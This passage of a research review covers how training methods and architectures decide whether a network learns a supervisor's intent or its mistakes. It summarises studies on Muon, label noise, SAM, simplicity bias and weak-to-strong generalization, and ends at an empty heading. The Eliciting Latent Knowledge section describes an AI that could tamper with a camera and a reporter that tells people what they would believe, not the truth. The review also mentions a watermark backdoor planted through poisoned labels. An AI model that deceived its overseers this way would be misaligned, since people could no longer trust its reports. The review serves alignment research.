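The same weakness appeared in a small transformer trained to continue sequences that go around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with SGD, it continued sequences with the unseen step −2 almost as well as those with step 2. After training with Muon, it did poorly on the unseen step, and networks trained with Adam and AdamW also seemed to miss the connection between the two steps. Showing the sequences in a planned order didn't help Muon, but controlling the order in which the weights learned did.

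All the labels in these experiments were correct, and the networks were small enough to train in minutes. Dragutinović and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train very large models stably with SGD, so the practical choice for those models is mostly between Adam and Muon. In concurrent work they cite, Yuxing Liu and colleagues found that GPT-2 models memorized more with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

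### Small batches bring back some of the order

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argue in *From Parallel to Sequential* that Muon learns in parallel when the gradient has no noise. Using only a small batch of examples for each step adds random error to the gradient, which partly restores sequential learning.

In the two-layer example, a full-batch Muon step depends only on whether the student's strength in a component is too low or too high, not on the size of the gap. Gradient noise sometimes sends the step the wrong way, more often when the gap is small. Suppose the gaps are 4 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The step goes the right way 65.5% of the time for the larger gap and 54% for the smaller one. On average, the student moves by 0.31 and 0.08 of a full step, so the larger gap closes about four times as fast as the smaller one, as it would under gradient descent. If the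 standard deviation is only 0.5, the average steps are 1.00 and 0.95, so the student learns the two components nearly in parallel.

For strong noise, the growth rate becomes proportional to √σ(s − σ) instead of σ(s − σ). The student again learns the strong component first, but with a modest lead. By the time it has learned 93% of the strong component, it has learned 58% of the weak one. If the weak component is the mistake, the lowest squared error is about 0.42, compared with 1 for the supervisor and 0.003 for gradient descent. Jacobs and Burkholz note that their equation doesn't reproduce the long delays seen in simulations, and suspect the cause is their assumption that noise is equally strong in every direction. More layers widen the gap between strong and weak components. The noise can even have infinite variance, because the size of a Muon step is limited however large the gradient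 error is.

The noise also affects which perfect fit the student reaches. For models that build each weight as a product of two parameters and start from tiny values, Jacobs and Burkholz prove that the smoothed dynamics minimize the sum of the weights' absolute values raised to the power 3/2. In the one-essay example, this gives weights of about (0.56, 2.22) on argument and length, compared with (1, 2) for ordinary gradient descent and (0, 2.5) for gradient descent on products of parameters. With more factors per weight, the power approaches 1 and the solution becomes sparser. In a simulation with 20 factors, full-batch training fitted the data with a dense, mostly wrong solution, while training with small batches or with noise added to the full gradient recovered the correct sparse one.

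The evidence from larger models is less direct. Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses substantially. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, the effective rank of the matrix that controls attention was about 42% higher with the largest batches than with the smallest. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they also scaled up the learning rate. A lower rank is consistent with sequential learning, but it doesn't show what the model learned first or whether it filtered out mistakes.

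Small batches also weren't enough for Muon to find a shared rule in the experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues, who used 64 images per step in the pixel task, 512 sequences in the cycle task, and one example of each training pairing in the task with seven sources. Batch noise can restore some of the order, but ordinary batches don't guarantee that a student finds a shared rule.

### Rare facts and noisy answers

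Equal steps have a clear advantage when part of the intent appears rarely in the training data. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model that stores facts as question-answer pairs, some much more common than others. With correct labels, gradient descent's loss on a fact that makes up a share p of the data is proportional to 1/(pt) after t steps, so a fact that is 100 times rarer has 100 times the loss. Simplified Muon learns all facts at nearly the same rate, and its loss falls exponentially.

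They then replace each answer, with probability α, by one drawn at random from all K answers. If K = 100 and α = 0.1, the correct answer appears 90.1% of the time and each wrong one 0.1%. The best possible student reproduces these probabilities, so it still ranks the correct answer first. Muon gets close to this student in a number of steps proportional to (log K)/η, where η is the learning rate. It then oscillates, with an excess loss at most on the order of η². Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps but cuts the bound on the excess loss to a quarter.

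For a fixed budget of T steps and a well-chosen learning rate, Muon's excess loss falls at least as fast as 1/T², ignoring logarithmic factors. If the frequency of the i-th most common group of facts is proportional to 1/i², gradient descent can't do better than about 1/√T. Taking 100 times as many steps reduces Muon's bound by a factor of 10,000 and gradient descent's by a factor of 10. In a test on handwritten digits where some classes were rare, Muon was about as accurate as AdamW on the common classes and more accurate on the rare ones.

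The analysis uses the average gradient over all possible noisy answers, so there are no fixed wrong answers to memorize and none of the batch noise that Jacobs and Burkholz study. It also doesn't cover a supervisor who always gives the same wrong answer to a rare question. Gradient descent would learn that answer late, along with the correct answers to other rare questions, while Muon would learn it as quickly as everything else.

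### Adam and the choice of coordinates

Adam evens out the gradient weight by weight, whereas Muon does so component by component. In the one-essay example, the gradient for length is always twice the gradient for argument, but Adam changes both weights by the same amount, so training ends at about (1.67, 1.67) instead of (1, 2). Muon would still end at (1, 2), because a single-row gradient has only one component, and rescaling it doesn't change its direction.

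The directions that Adam treats equally depend on how we describe the inputs. Li and colleagues show this with sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. If each weight corresponded to one question-answer pair, sign descent would do as well as Muon. But in a real network the facts are spread across many weights, so the common facts determine most of the signs. In their simulations, sign descent failed to learn rare facts reliably and oscillated at a high loss. AdamW also oscillated and learned the groups of facts unevenly.

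Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, studied how the optimizer affects memorization in image classifiers. They trained networks, some on data with 20% wrong labels, for up to 4,000 epochs and measured how similar each layer's responses were at different points in training. The change from learning general patterns to memorizing exceptions was more abrupt with SGD than with Adam. It was also more abrupt in a vision transformer than in a ResNet. The transformer's layers all changed at about the same time, unlike the ResNet's. An abrupt change might make it easier to find a good stopping time, but Sharon and Dar did not test this.

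### Adding fresh mistakes on purpose

Some training methods deliberately add noise to the labels. Label-noise gradient descent flips a small random share of the labels at each step and restores them before the next. This can reduce memorization, because each flip disappears before the model can memorize it.

*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a two-layer network whose inputs contain a weak signal that reveals the class and a much stronger patch of random noise. All the original labels are correct. Under ordinary gradient descent, the network fits them by memorizing each example's noise patch, and its error rate on new inputs is at least 24%. When labels are randomly flipped during training, the training loss remains high, but the error rate on new inputs is at most 2 exp(−Cd/n²) for n training examples and d-dimensional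 noise, where C is a constant.

Flipping labels during training limits how strongly the network memorizes each example. If an example's label never changes, every step pushes the prediction further towards that label. If a tenth of the steps flip the label, those steps push a confident prediction strongly the other way. The pushes balance when the network gives the label a probability of 0.9, so training stops strengthening what the network has memorized. A flip fully affects the noise patch of its own example, but its effect on the shared signal averages out over the training set. Huang and colleagues prove that memorization then fluctuates around a constant level while the signal keeps growing until it dominates on new inputs.

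The theorem requires d to be large compared with n², but the benefit still appeared in a simulation with 200 examples and 2,000 dimensions, where d is much smaller than n². Huang and colleagues also trained an image classifier on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with added visual noise, flipping 20% of the labels at each step. Flipping labels gave higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent at every level of visual noise, and the advantage grew with the noise.

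Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, find a second effect, which we can see in a student with one weight per layer. Its prediction is a × w for an input of 1. Let r be the prediction minus the noisy label, and η the learning rate. A step changes w to w − ηra and a to a − ηrw, so the difference between the squared weights changes by an exact factor:

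new (w² − a²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (w² − a²).

With fixed labels, r goes to zero as the student fits them, and the difference stops changing. Noise redrawn at each step keeps r away from zero, so the difference keeps shrinking. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and noise of ±1, each step near a good fit multiplies the difference by about 0.99, which halves it in about 70 steps. If a network starts with large weights in the first layer and small ones in the second, its first-layer weights therefore lose most of their size.

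In this first phase, the network stops behaving like a kernel model with fixed features. In the second, its small weights line up with the direction that fits the correct labels, much as they would have if training had started from small weights. Zhang and colleagues analyze this second phase using gradient descent without the added noise, and their theorems assume a learning rate far below practical values. In an experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, however, randomly flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels during training raised test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. The networks also kept more of their accuracy when many of their weights were removed.

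Both groups started from correct labels. A supervisor's mistakes usually stay the same throughout training, so the student can memorize them. Fresh flips may limit how strongly it memorizes them, but they provide no information about which labels were originally wrong. If a grader passes every long, weak essay and training flips a tenth of the labels at each step, the student still sees "pass" for these essays 90% of the time, so it becomes less confident in the grader's mistake but doesn't learn to correct it.

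### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Each step first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update the original weights. This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one.

Pierre Foret and colleagues, who introduced SAM in 2021, also tested it on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels that stayed the same throughout training. SAM was about as robust as methods designed for noisy labels.

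SAM can help correct labels dominate training for longer. Suppose a two-class student has learned the general pattern and gives a correct label a probability of 88% and a wrong one 12%. The wrong label then pushes on the weights about seven times as hard as the correct one (0.88 against 0.12). If SAM's first move lowers each example's score for its label by 1, the pushes become 0.95 and 0.27, and the ratio falls to about 3.5. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024), Christina Baek and colleagues proved that SAM gives more weight to correctly labeled examples in linear logistic regression. But when they removed this effect from SAM in deep networks, robustness didn't fall. They attribute most of the benefit there to SAM's effect on how the network's outputs respond to its weights. They also found that accuracy peaks well before the end of training, so early stopping is still needed with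 SAM.

Zhang and colleagues connect SAM to label noise. In simulations of their linear network, SAM produced the same two phases of shrinking and aligning weights. However, Huang and colleagues point out that an earlier proof of SAM's advantage over SGD required the data to have a signal of a certain minimum strength, which label-noise gradient descent doesn't need.

### Does the preference come from the optimizer or the architecture?

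A preference that we attribute to the optimizer may already be present in the network's design. If we draw both weights of the one-essay grader at random from the same bell curve centered on zero and keep only the draws that fit the label, the average of these graders is (1, 2), the same solution gradient descent finds. This procedure uses no gradient, so the preference comes from how the model turns weights into grades and from the range of weights we sample.

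In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues fit neural networks without using gradients. One method draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. Another starts with a set of weights and searches for better ones. On small training sets, where such methods are feasible, the resulting networks were about as accurate on new examples as those trained with SGD. The researchers conclude that good generalization doesn't depend strongly on the choice of optimizer.

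Chris Mingard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. They trained networks many times and recorded how often SGD arrived at each set of predictions on a group of test images. They also estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce the same predictions. The two probabilities were strongly correlated across several architectures and data sets, and both tended to be higher for more accurate predictions. The optimizer and its settings also made a difference, but Mingard and colleagues regard this effect as secondary.

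In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein replied by comparing random and SGD-trained networks of different sizes, again on small training sets. Greater width improved generalization in the SGD-trained networks but not in the random networks that fitted the data. Greater depth worsened generalization similarly in both. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the effect of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture.

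In the task with seven sources, SGD and simplified Muon trained the same network on the same pairings with different results, so the architecture alone doesn't determine what is learned. The sampling experiments also don't show which labels a student fits first, because they compare only networks that already fit their training labels. What an early-stopped student learns depends on that order. But Sharon and Dar compared a vision transformer with a ResNet and found that the architecture affects the order too. An optimizer that filters out a supervisor's mistakes in one network may therefore do so less well in another.

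## When the mistake is easier to learn than the intent

If a supervisor's mistakes follow a simple feature, such as an essay's length, and the intent is harder to learn, a preference for simple patterns tends to make the student learn the mistakes instead of the intent. It can even lead the student to make mistakes that the supervisor never made.

### Networks that ignore the better feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure how simple a feature is by counting the cuts needed to separate two classes with it. One cut on length is enough if every passing essay is longer than every failing one, but four cuts are needed if passes and fails alternate in five bands along another feature.

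Researchers built a data set with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One feature could separate the classes with a single cut, while the other 49 needed four. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling all 49 complex features left the predictions unchanged, but shuffling the simple one lowered accuracy to chance. When the simple feature was removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the complex ones, so they were able to learn them.

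Image classifiers behaved the same way. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten zero above a picture of a car for one class, and a handwritten one above a picture of a truck for the other. Four standard architectures used only the digits, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it couldn't rely on the digits.

In the most troubling experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while the complex features, now with seven bands, always did. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. They fitted at least 98% of the training labels, so they must have memorized many of the examples that the simple feature couldn't explain. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't fix this. Every label was correct, so all the errors came from the networks' bias toward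 the simple feature.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and a feature with three bands. After a few steps, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. A likely reason is that one class lies in the middle band and the other on both sides of it, so the three-band feature has the same average in both classes. At first, the two outer bands push the weights in opposite directions, and these effects cancel. The signal that could appear as ν or −ν in the experiments by Oh and colleagues was hard to learn for the same reason.

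Networks give up more accuracy for simplicity when the difference in difficulty between features is larger. Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, stacked handwritten digits on pictures of clothing. When both predicted the label perfectly, networks used the digits. When the digits were right only 95% of the time, the networks relied on the clothing instead. Their accuracy was 93.1% with the digits shuffled and 56.5% with the clothing shuffled. Clothing is probably only slightly harder to learn than digits, whereas a seven-band feature is much harder than a single cut.

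*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives another, rigorous definition of simplicity for networks with one hidden layer, based on whether the network relies on a low-dimensional projection of its input. Simplicity bias can also do harm without a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) shows that a network can do worse on one group just because that group's examples are more complex for it, even when the data are balanced.

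### How a shortcut removes the gradient

With cross-entropy loss, an example stops changing the weights once the student predicts its label confidently. If a shortcut is enough to predict the label, little gradient remains for learning the intended feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case of this effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

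Suppose a grader means to pass essays with sound arguments but passes long ones instead. Of 100 essays, 90 are either long and sound or short and unsound, so the grader gets them right. The other 10 are long and unsound or short and sound, so the grader gets them wrong. We train a linear student with logistic loss on both features, coded as +1 or −1.

The 90 undisputed essays push the argument weight up and the 10 disputed ones push it down. All 100 push the length weight up. Each push is again proportional to the essay's residual. With gradient flow from zero, we can solve this example exactly:

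| Training time t | Weight on length | Weight on argument | Push on length | Push on argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.084 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 4.03 | 1.14 | 0.010 | −0.0001 |

The argument weight settles at ½ ln 9, or about 1.10, while the length weight grows forever. The student's predictions on the disputed essays follow length from the first step, so the grader's mistakes remain uncorrected no matter when training stops.

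If we hide the length, training on the same labels produces a student with an argument weight of ln 9, or about 2.20, that judges all 100 essays correctly. Without the length, the student can't distinguish the ten mistakes from random exceptions. If we instead keep the length but code the argument as +2 or −2, the student follows the argument at first and reproduces the grader's mistakes only later, so early stopping helps.

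In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained model's response to the second. For cross-entropy loss with a weight penalty, they prove that this happens in very wide networks, which behave like kernel models, when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly across the training examples. With squared loss, the directions of a kernel model evolve independently, as in the earlier spectral filters.

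One small demonstration used two curved groups of points, shifted just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them. After the shift, a network with 500 hidden units no longer used the vertical axis and drew its boundary very close to the points. Neither weight decay nor Adam restored the curved boundary it had learned before.

One remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared size of the network's output scores. This stops the scores from growing far, so every example keeps some gradient. In one test, the task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, but an added color matched the label 85% of the time on average in training. In the test images, the color matched only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling,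 and 73.0% for a network trained on gray images.

However, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the penalty's settings using the test images, which they acknowledge isn't possible in general. Color predicts the training labels better than shape does, so the information that the model should use shape came from outside those labels.

In the essay example, spectral decoupling makes the problem worse. The penalty pushes the student towards equal confidence in the labels of all 100 essays, and the only linear student that achieves this gives the argument zero weight. Balanced learning helps when the labels support both features, but here length explains every label, so the argument adds no further information.

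As a remedy, Vashisht and colleagues first trained networks with 10% of the labels randomly wrong, then with the correct labels. In a test with birds on land or water backgrounds, accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings rose from 38.5% to 44.1%, but accuracy on other birds fell from 85.2% to 78.1%. They suggest that fitting the random labels gives the network a complicated decision boundary that later training doesn't fully simplify.

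### Random, class-based and human mistakes

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, compared two kinds of mistakes by corrupting the same number of labels in each case. They either spread the wrong labels over all the other classes or gave all the mislabeled examples in a class the same wrong label. They call the second kind of error systematic.

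| Correct labels | MNIST, spread | MNIST, concentrated | CIFAR-10, spread | CIFAR-10, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91.18% | 80.74% | 73.60% | 73.47% |
| 90% | 92.50% | 92.35% | 86.13% | 86.63% |

On a small sample of MNIST with 30% of the labels wrong, concentrating the mistakes lowered accuracy by ten points. On CIFAR-10 it made no difference. The larger CIFAR-10 network may have memorized both kinds of mistakes so thoroughly that concentrating them hardly mattered, but the experiment doesn't show whether this is the reason.

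These errors are still mostly random by the definition used here, because nothing in an image predicts whether its label will be wrong. The true class determines only which wrong label the image may receive. The same is true of the structured noise that Rolnick and colleagues used.

Shen and Sanghavi ran another experiment with fully predictable label errors. They stamped a small watermark on 250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same wrong class. These images were only 0.5% of the training set, but the trained networks gave the planted class to 96% to 98% of new images with the watermark. The networks also classified about 90% of ordinary images correctly. Testing on ordinary images didn't reveal the mistake because those images don't have the watermark.

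Early stopping still helped. The method trains briefly, discards the examples with the highest loss, and repeats this several times before a full training run. It cut the rate at which networks followed the watermark to between 0.1% and 1.3%, and it worked poorly without the brief rounds. The watermark is simple but rare, so the networks must have learned the common patterns first. A preference for longer essays affects many more labels, so it would leave less time between learning the intent and learning the mistake.

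Real annotators' mistakes lie between these extremes. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, three workers per image. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong. The researchers also made a harder set by choosing a wrong label for every image that had received at least one, which raised the share of errors to 40%.

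Wei and colleagues divided each class into five clusters of similar images to check whether the labeling errors depended on the image. The workers' confusions differed between clusters far more than chance would explain. The researchers then generated synthetic labels with the same overall confusion rates between classes, but with errors that didn't depend on the image. At the 40% error rate, a standard network scored 77.7% after training on the human labels and nine points more after training on the synthetic ones. At the 18% error rate, the gap was between 4.5 and 6 points. The networks also became confident in the human mistakes more readily than in the synthetic ones, probably because people mislabel ambiguous images, where the wrong class fits what the image shows.

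On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was only 1.2 points. Some of the workers' labels that were counted as mistakes may not be wrong. For example, many workers chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, but the official label is "flatfish".

Even so, the networks were more accurate than the workers' labels they were trained on. In one set of individual labels, 82.8% were right, and the network trained on them classified 85.0% of new images correctly. In the harder set, 59.8% of the labels were right and the network scored 77.7%. Early-learning regularization, the method that protects what a network learned first, scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher with human labels than with synthetic ones on CIFAR-10. So networks probably still learn most of the correct labels before the human mistakes, though these mistakes are easier to learn than random ones.

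### Architectures that fit the mistake

How easy a function is to learn also depends on the network. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines an architecture as aligned with a function if each of its modules can learn one part of the function from few examples. The part that needs the most examples determines the degree of alignment. The paper proposes that a network is robust when its architecture is better aligned with the intended function than with the errors.

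One way to measure robustness to flawed labels is to train a network on them, freeze it, train a new linear layer on its internal features with a small number of correct labels, and test the result. This shows whether the features still contain the intended answer, even if the network's own output is wrong.

In one experiment, the intended label of a graph was the largest number attached to any of its nodes, and the wrong label was the largest number of connections any node had. Three networks made large errors after training on many wrong labels. The new linear layer reduced the error about tenfold for a network that ignores connections and a thousandfold for one that takes maxima at every stage. It hardly helped a network that sums over neighbors, because summing makes connections easy to count.

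Li and colleagues reversed the usual ranking of architectures in an image experiment. They colored one pixel in each CIFAR-10 image and made its position the correct label. The wrong labels were the objects in the pictures. A fully connected network learns pixel positions from fewer examples than a convolutional network, which is better at recognizing objects.

| Share of labels replaced by the object's class | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
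|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 68.1% |
| 75% | 60.2% | 27.0% |

If the object were the intended label and the pixel the mistake, the convolutional network's advantage would presumably return. No architecture is robust to every kind of flawed label. In practice, people's mistakes are difficult to separate from the task because both often involve the same kinds of features. For example, a network that is good at recognizing animals can also recognize which deer people tend to call horses.

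Li and colleagues prove their hypothesis only for a simplified case, in which the intended function and the error can both be computed from the same intermediate features, and the intended function is linear in them. In this case, learning the error preserves the features needed to compute the intended function, but getting the intended answers from those features still requires correct labels.

### Supervisors and students with different data

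A mistake can also become more or less harmful because the student sees a different mix of inputs than the supervisor did. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies this for a weak supervisor and a stronger, pretrained student. For example, most cows in photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. The exceptions, such as a cow on sand, form a minority group. Let a be the minority's share of the supervisor's correctly labeled training data, b its share of the inputs that the supervisor labels for the student, and c its share of the test data.

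In their linear model, a set of core features, such as the animal's shape, determines the intended answer. The supervisor's representation mixes these with k − 1 background features. The student's representation mixes them with fewer. Both models could express the intent exactly, so all errors come from noise in the supervisor's training labels. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, their squared errors are proportional to

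supervisor: k + M(c − a)²

student: 1 + M(b − a)²

where M measures how far apart the groups lie in the supervisor's background features, relative to the variation within a group.

The squared difference arises for the same reason as in fitting a line to noisy points. The line is most reliable at the average of its data, and its expected squared error grows with the squared distance from that average. Likewise, the supervisor's labels are most reliable at the average background of its own training data. The student can't reproduce how the supervisor's errors vary with the background, so it learns the average error over its own inputs. The further the average background in the student's inputs is from the supervisor's, the larger the error the student inherits.

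With k = 2, M = 20, a = 0.4 and a balanced test set (c = 0.5), the supervisor's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1.0 when b = 0.4 and 1.2 when b = 0.5. When b = 0.1, the student's error rises to 2.8, so it does worse than its supervisor however many labels it gets. If the two models represent the background in similar ways, the student inherits more of the supervisor's errors, and the best value of b can move away from a.

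If the supervisor learned from unbalanced data, balancing the student's data can reduce the student's gain, because the student then trains on more of the inputs that the supervisor labels badly.

Liu and colleagues checked this with five pretrained vision models, training only the final layer of each. Their four benchmarks were Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, where the background is misleading, BFFHQ, where age and gender are correlated, and a set of cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes. The minority made up 0% to 5% of the original training data. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, the student's average gain increased with the minority's share of the student's inputs. When the supervisor was trained on the original data, the gain was positive for students with the same mix and shrank as their data became more balanced.

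Their remedy trains the student a second time, only on the inputs where it was most confident after the first round. It also replaces cross-entropy with the loss (1 − P^q)/q, where P is the probability the student assigns to the supervisor's label and q is between 0 and 1. For q = 0.5, a label with a probability of 1% gives a loss of 1.8 instead of 4.6, so labels to which the student assigns a low probability have less influence.

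The method needs no group labels, and it improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, and it was 21% on the worst-served group in Waterbirds. Selecting confident examples added 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points to average accuracy, and the new loss added 0.5 to 3.5. When the supervisor was unbalanced and the student data was balanced, the selection worked mostly by removing minority inputs, which brought b closer to a.

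The theory doesn't cover the danger in the essay example, though, because the theory's supervisor doesn't consistently favor one background. Noise in a small training set pushed its weights in one direction, and a different training set would have pushed them in another. If a supervisor always passes long essays, a student that has learned this will be very confident about long essays, so selecting by confidence would keep the supervisor's labels on them.

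### Predicting the supervisor or answering correctly

A capable student could in principle learn all of the supervisor's mistakes at once by learning to predict what the supervisor would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond. Its prediction model predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted videos look good. But some of those plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To detect this, people train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the prediction model's internal state.

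People can label only the cases they understand. Two different reporters would fit those labels. A *direct translator* looks up where the diamond is in the prediction model's internal state and puts this into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answer unless the video misleads people.

Any mistake in the labels favors the simulator, because the simulator reproduces it and the translator doesn't. But training could produce the simulator even if people label every training case correctly, because the two reporters then have the same loss and the implicit bias determines which one is learned. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which one gradient descent would find. They are looking for a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method that could plausibly fail.

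The argument that the simulator is easier to learn rests on complexity. As the prediction model grows, its internal description of the world may become very different from ours, and translating it may take an ever longer set of rules. A model of human judgment need not grow with it, since people stay the same. This argument assumes that people judge without help. If they use AI assistants that improve along with the prediction model, the simulator has to model the assistants too.

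The opposing argument is that the truth is the more compact explanation. The prediction model must already represent what happened to the diamond in order to predict the video. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer. For example, if the model stores what is at every position in space, a short search finds the diamond. The simulator would need a whole model of how people reason from videos.

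Suppose, for illustration, that the translator has a complexity of 1,000 units and the simulator 5,000, and that each label a reporter doesn't explain adds 10 units because it has to be stored as an exception. The translator then has the lower total as long as people make fewer than 400 predictable mistakes. If 1% of the labels contain such mistakes, the simulator has the lower total after 40,000 labels. Random mistakes don't affect the comparison, because neither reporter can predict them. So even if the translator has the lower total at first, more labels from the same people can shift the advantage to the simulator.

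A student also has simpler options than simulating a whole person. It could keep the translator and add a small correction, such as "answer yes whenever the video looks normal". If the correction adds 50 units, it saves as much as it adds after five mistakes. The truth would still be the more compact core of the explanation, but the answers would be wrong exactly where people are fooled.

Some proposals try to make training less likely to favor the simulator. *ELK contest submission* suggests making the prediction model depend on the reporter's answers. A simulator discards information about what really happened, so predictions that need this information would get worse. This works only if human terms can express what the predictions require, and the answers might instead carry the information in a private code. Other proposals add penalties meant to single out simulators. Alignment Research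 Center's *ELK prize results* points out that if simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating, a scrambled simulator that avoids the penalty will still be simpler and faster than the translator.

Experiments on images support parts of both arguments. The networks of Shah and colleagues relied on a simple feature instead of one that fitted the labels better, so a network could learn a simulator because it is simpler, even if the labels contain no mistakes. But networks trained on individual human labels were somewhat more accurate than those labels, although the workers' mistakes were partly predictable. These classifiers had to learn both the task and the mistakes from the labels. The argument for truth relies on a student that has already learned about the world elsewhere, as language models have. Researchers can test the argument on language models by making the weak label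 trivial to copy.

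## Language models trained on weak labels and wrong rewards

Pretraining has usually taught a language model much of what a task requires before developers fine-tune it on that task. Flawed labels may then be enough to show the model which task the supervisor meant, or it may learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how much of each happens in models that OpenAI had pretrained on the same data as GPT-4. The models' pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

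### How much of the gap the students recovered

The tasks were 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles that ask for the best move, and the comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. On each task, a small model supervised a larger one, and Burns and colleagues summarized the results as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

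PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after fine-tuning on correct labels. PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, negative if it does worse, and 1 if the weak labels work as well as correct ones.

On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even when the student had used many orders of magnitude more compute than its supervisor, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were similar in size. With the supervisor held fixed, it fell as the student grew. On the reward-model data, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

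The pretraining text may already have contained people's answers to similar questions. To test weak labels without this possible advantage, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a linear layer on top of DINO, a vision model pretrained without any labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the images correctly, the student 64.2%, and a student trained on correct labels 74.9%, so PGR was 41.5%. Weak labels can therefore help even if the student has never seen the task's labels before.

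### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

On the language tasks, stopping at the step with the highest accuracy on correct labels raised PGR 15 percentage points above its value at the end of training. A trainer who has only weak labels can't do this. Stopping based on held-out weak labels gave a PGR 10 points lower than stopping on correct labels, so it captured only about a third of the gain. We would expect this if some of the mistakes recur in the held-out labels. On the reward-model data, stopping on correct labels added about 5 points.

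When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The student had seen each example at most once, so repeated exposure to particular wrong labels can't explain the fall. It must have learned patterns in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new questions.

The students' agreement with their supervisors also shows that they copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A student that is always right agrees with it 70% of the time, while one that copies half of its mistakes and gets everything else right agrees 85% of the time. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

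However, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. They warn against relying on this, because a future model that has learned from large amounts of human writing may predict people's mistakes much more easily than these students could predict a small model's.

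More training brings a student closer to its supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times √D, where D measures how much their predictions disagree. If training cuts D to a hundredth, the limit on how far the student can improve on the supervisor falls to a tenth. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models to recognize the more harmless of two replies, using 4,000 weakly labeled examples. With more epochs, the students' accuracy fell towards the supervisor's. GPT-2-XL fell below its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2, which scored 90.95%. Perfect imitation would have made their accuracy equal, so the larger model had probably also memorized individual labels in a way that harmed its other predictions.

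### Which remedies helped

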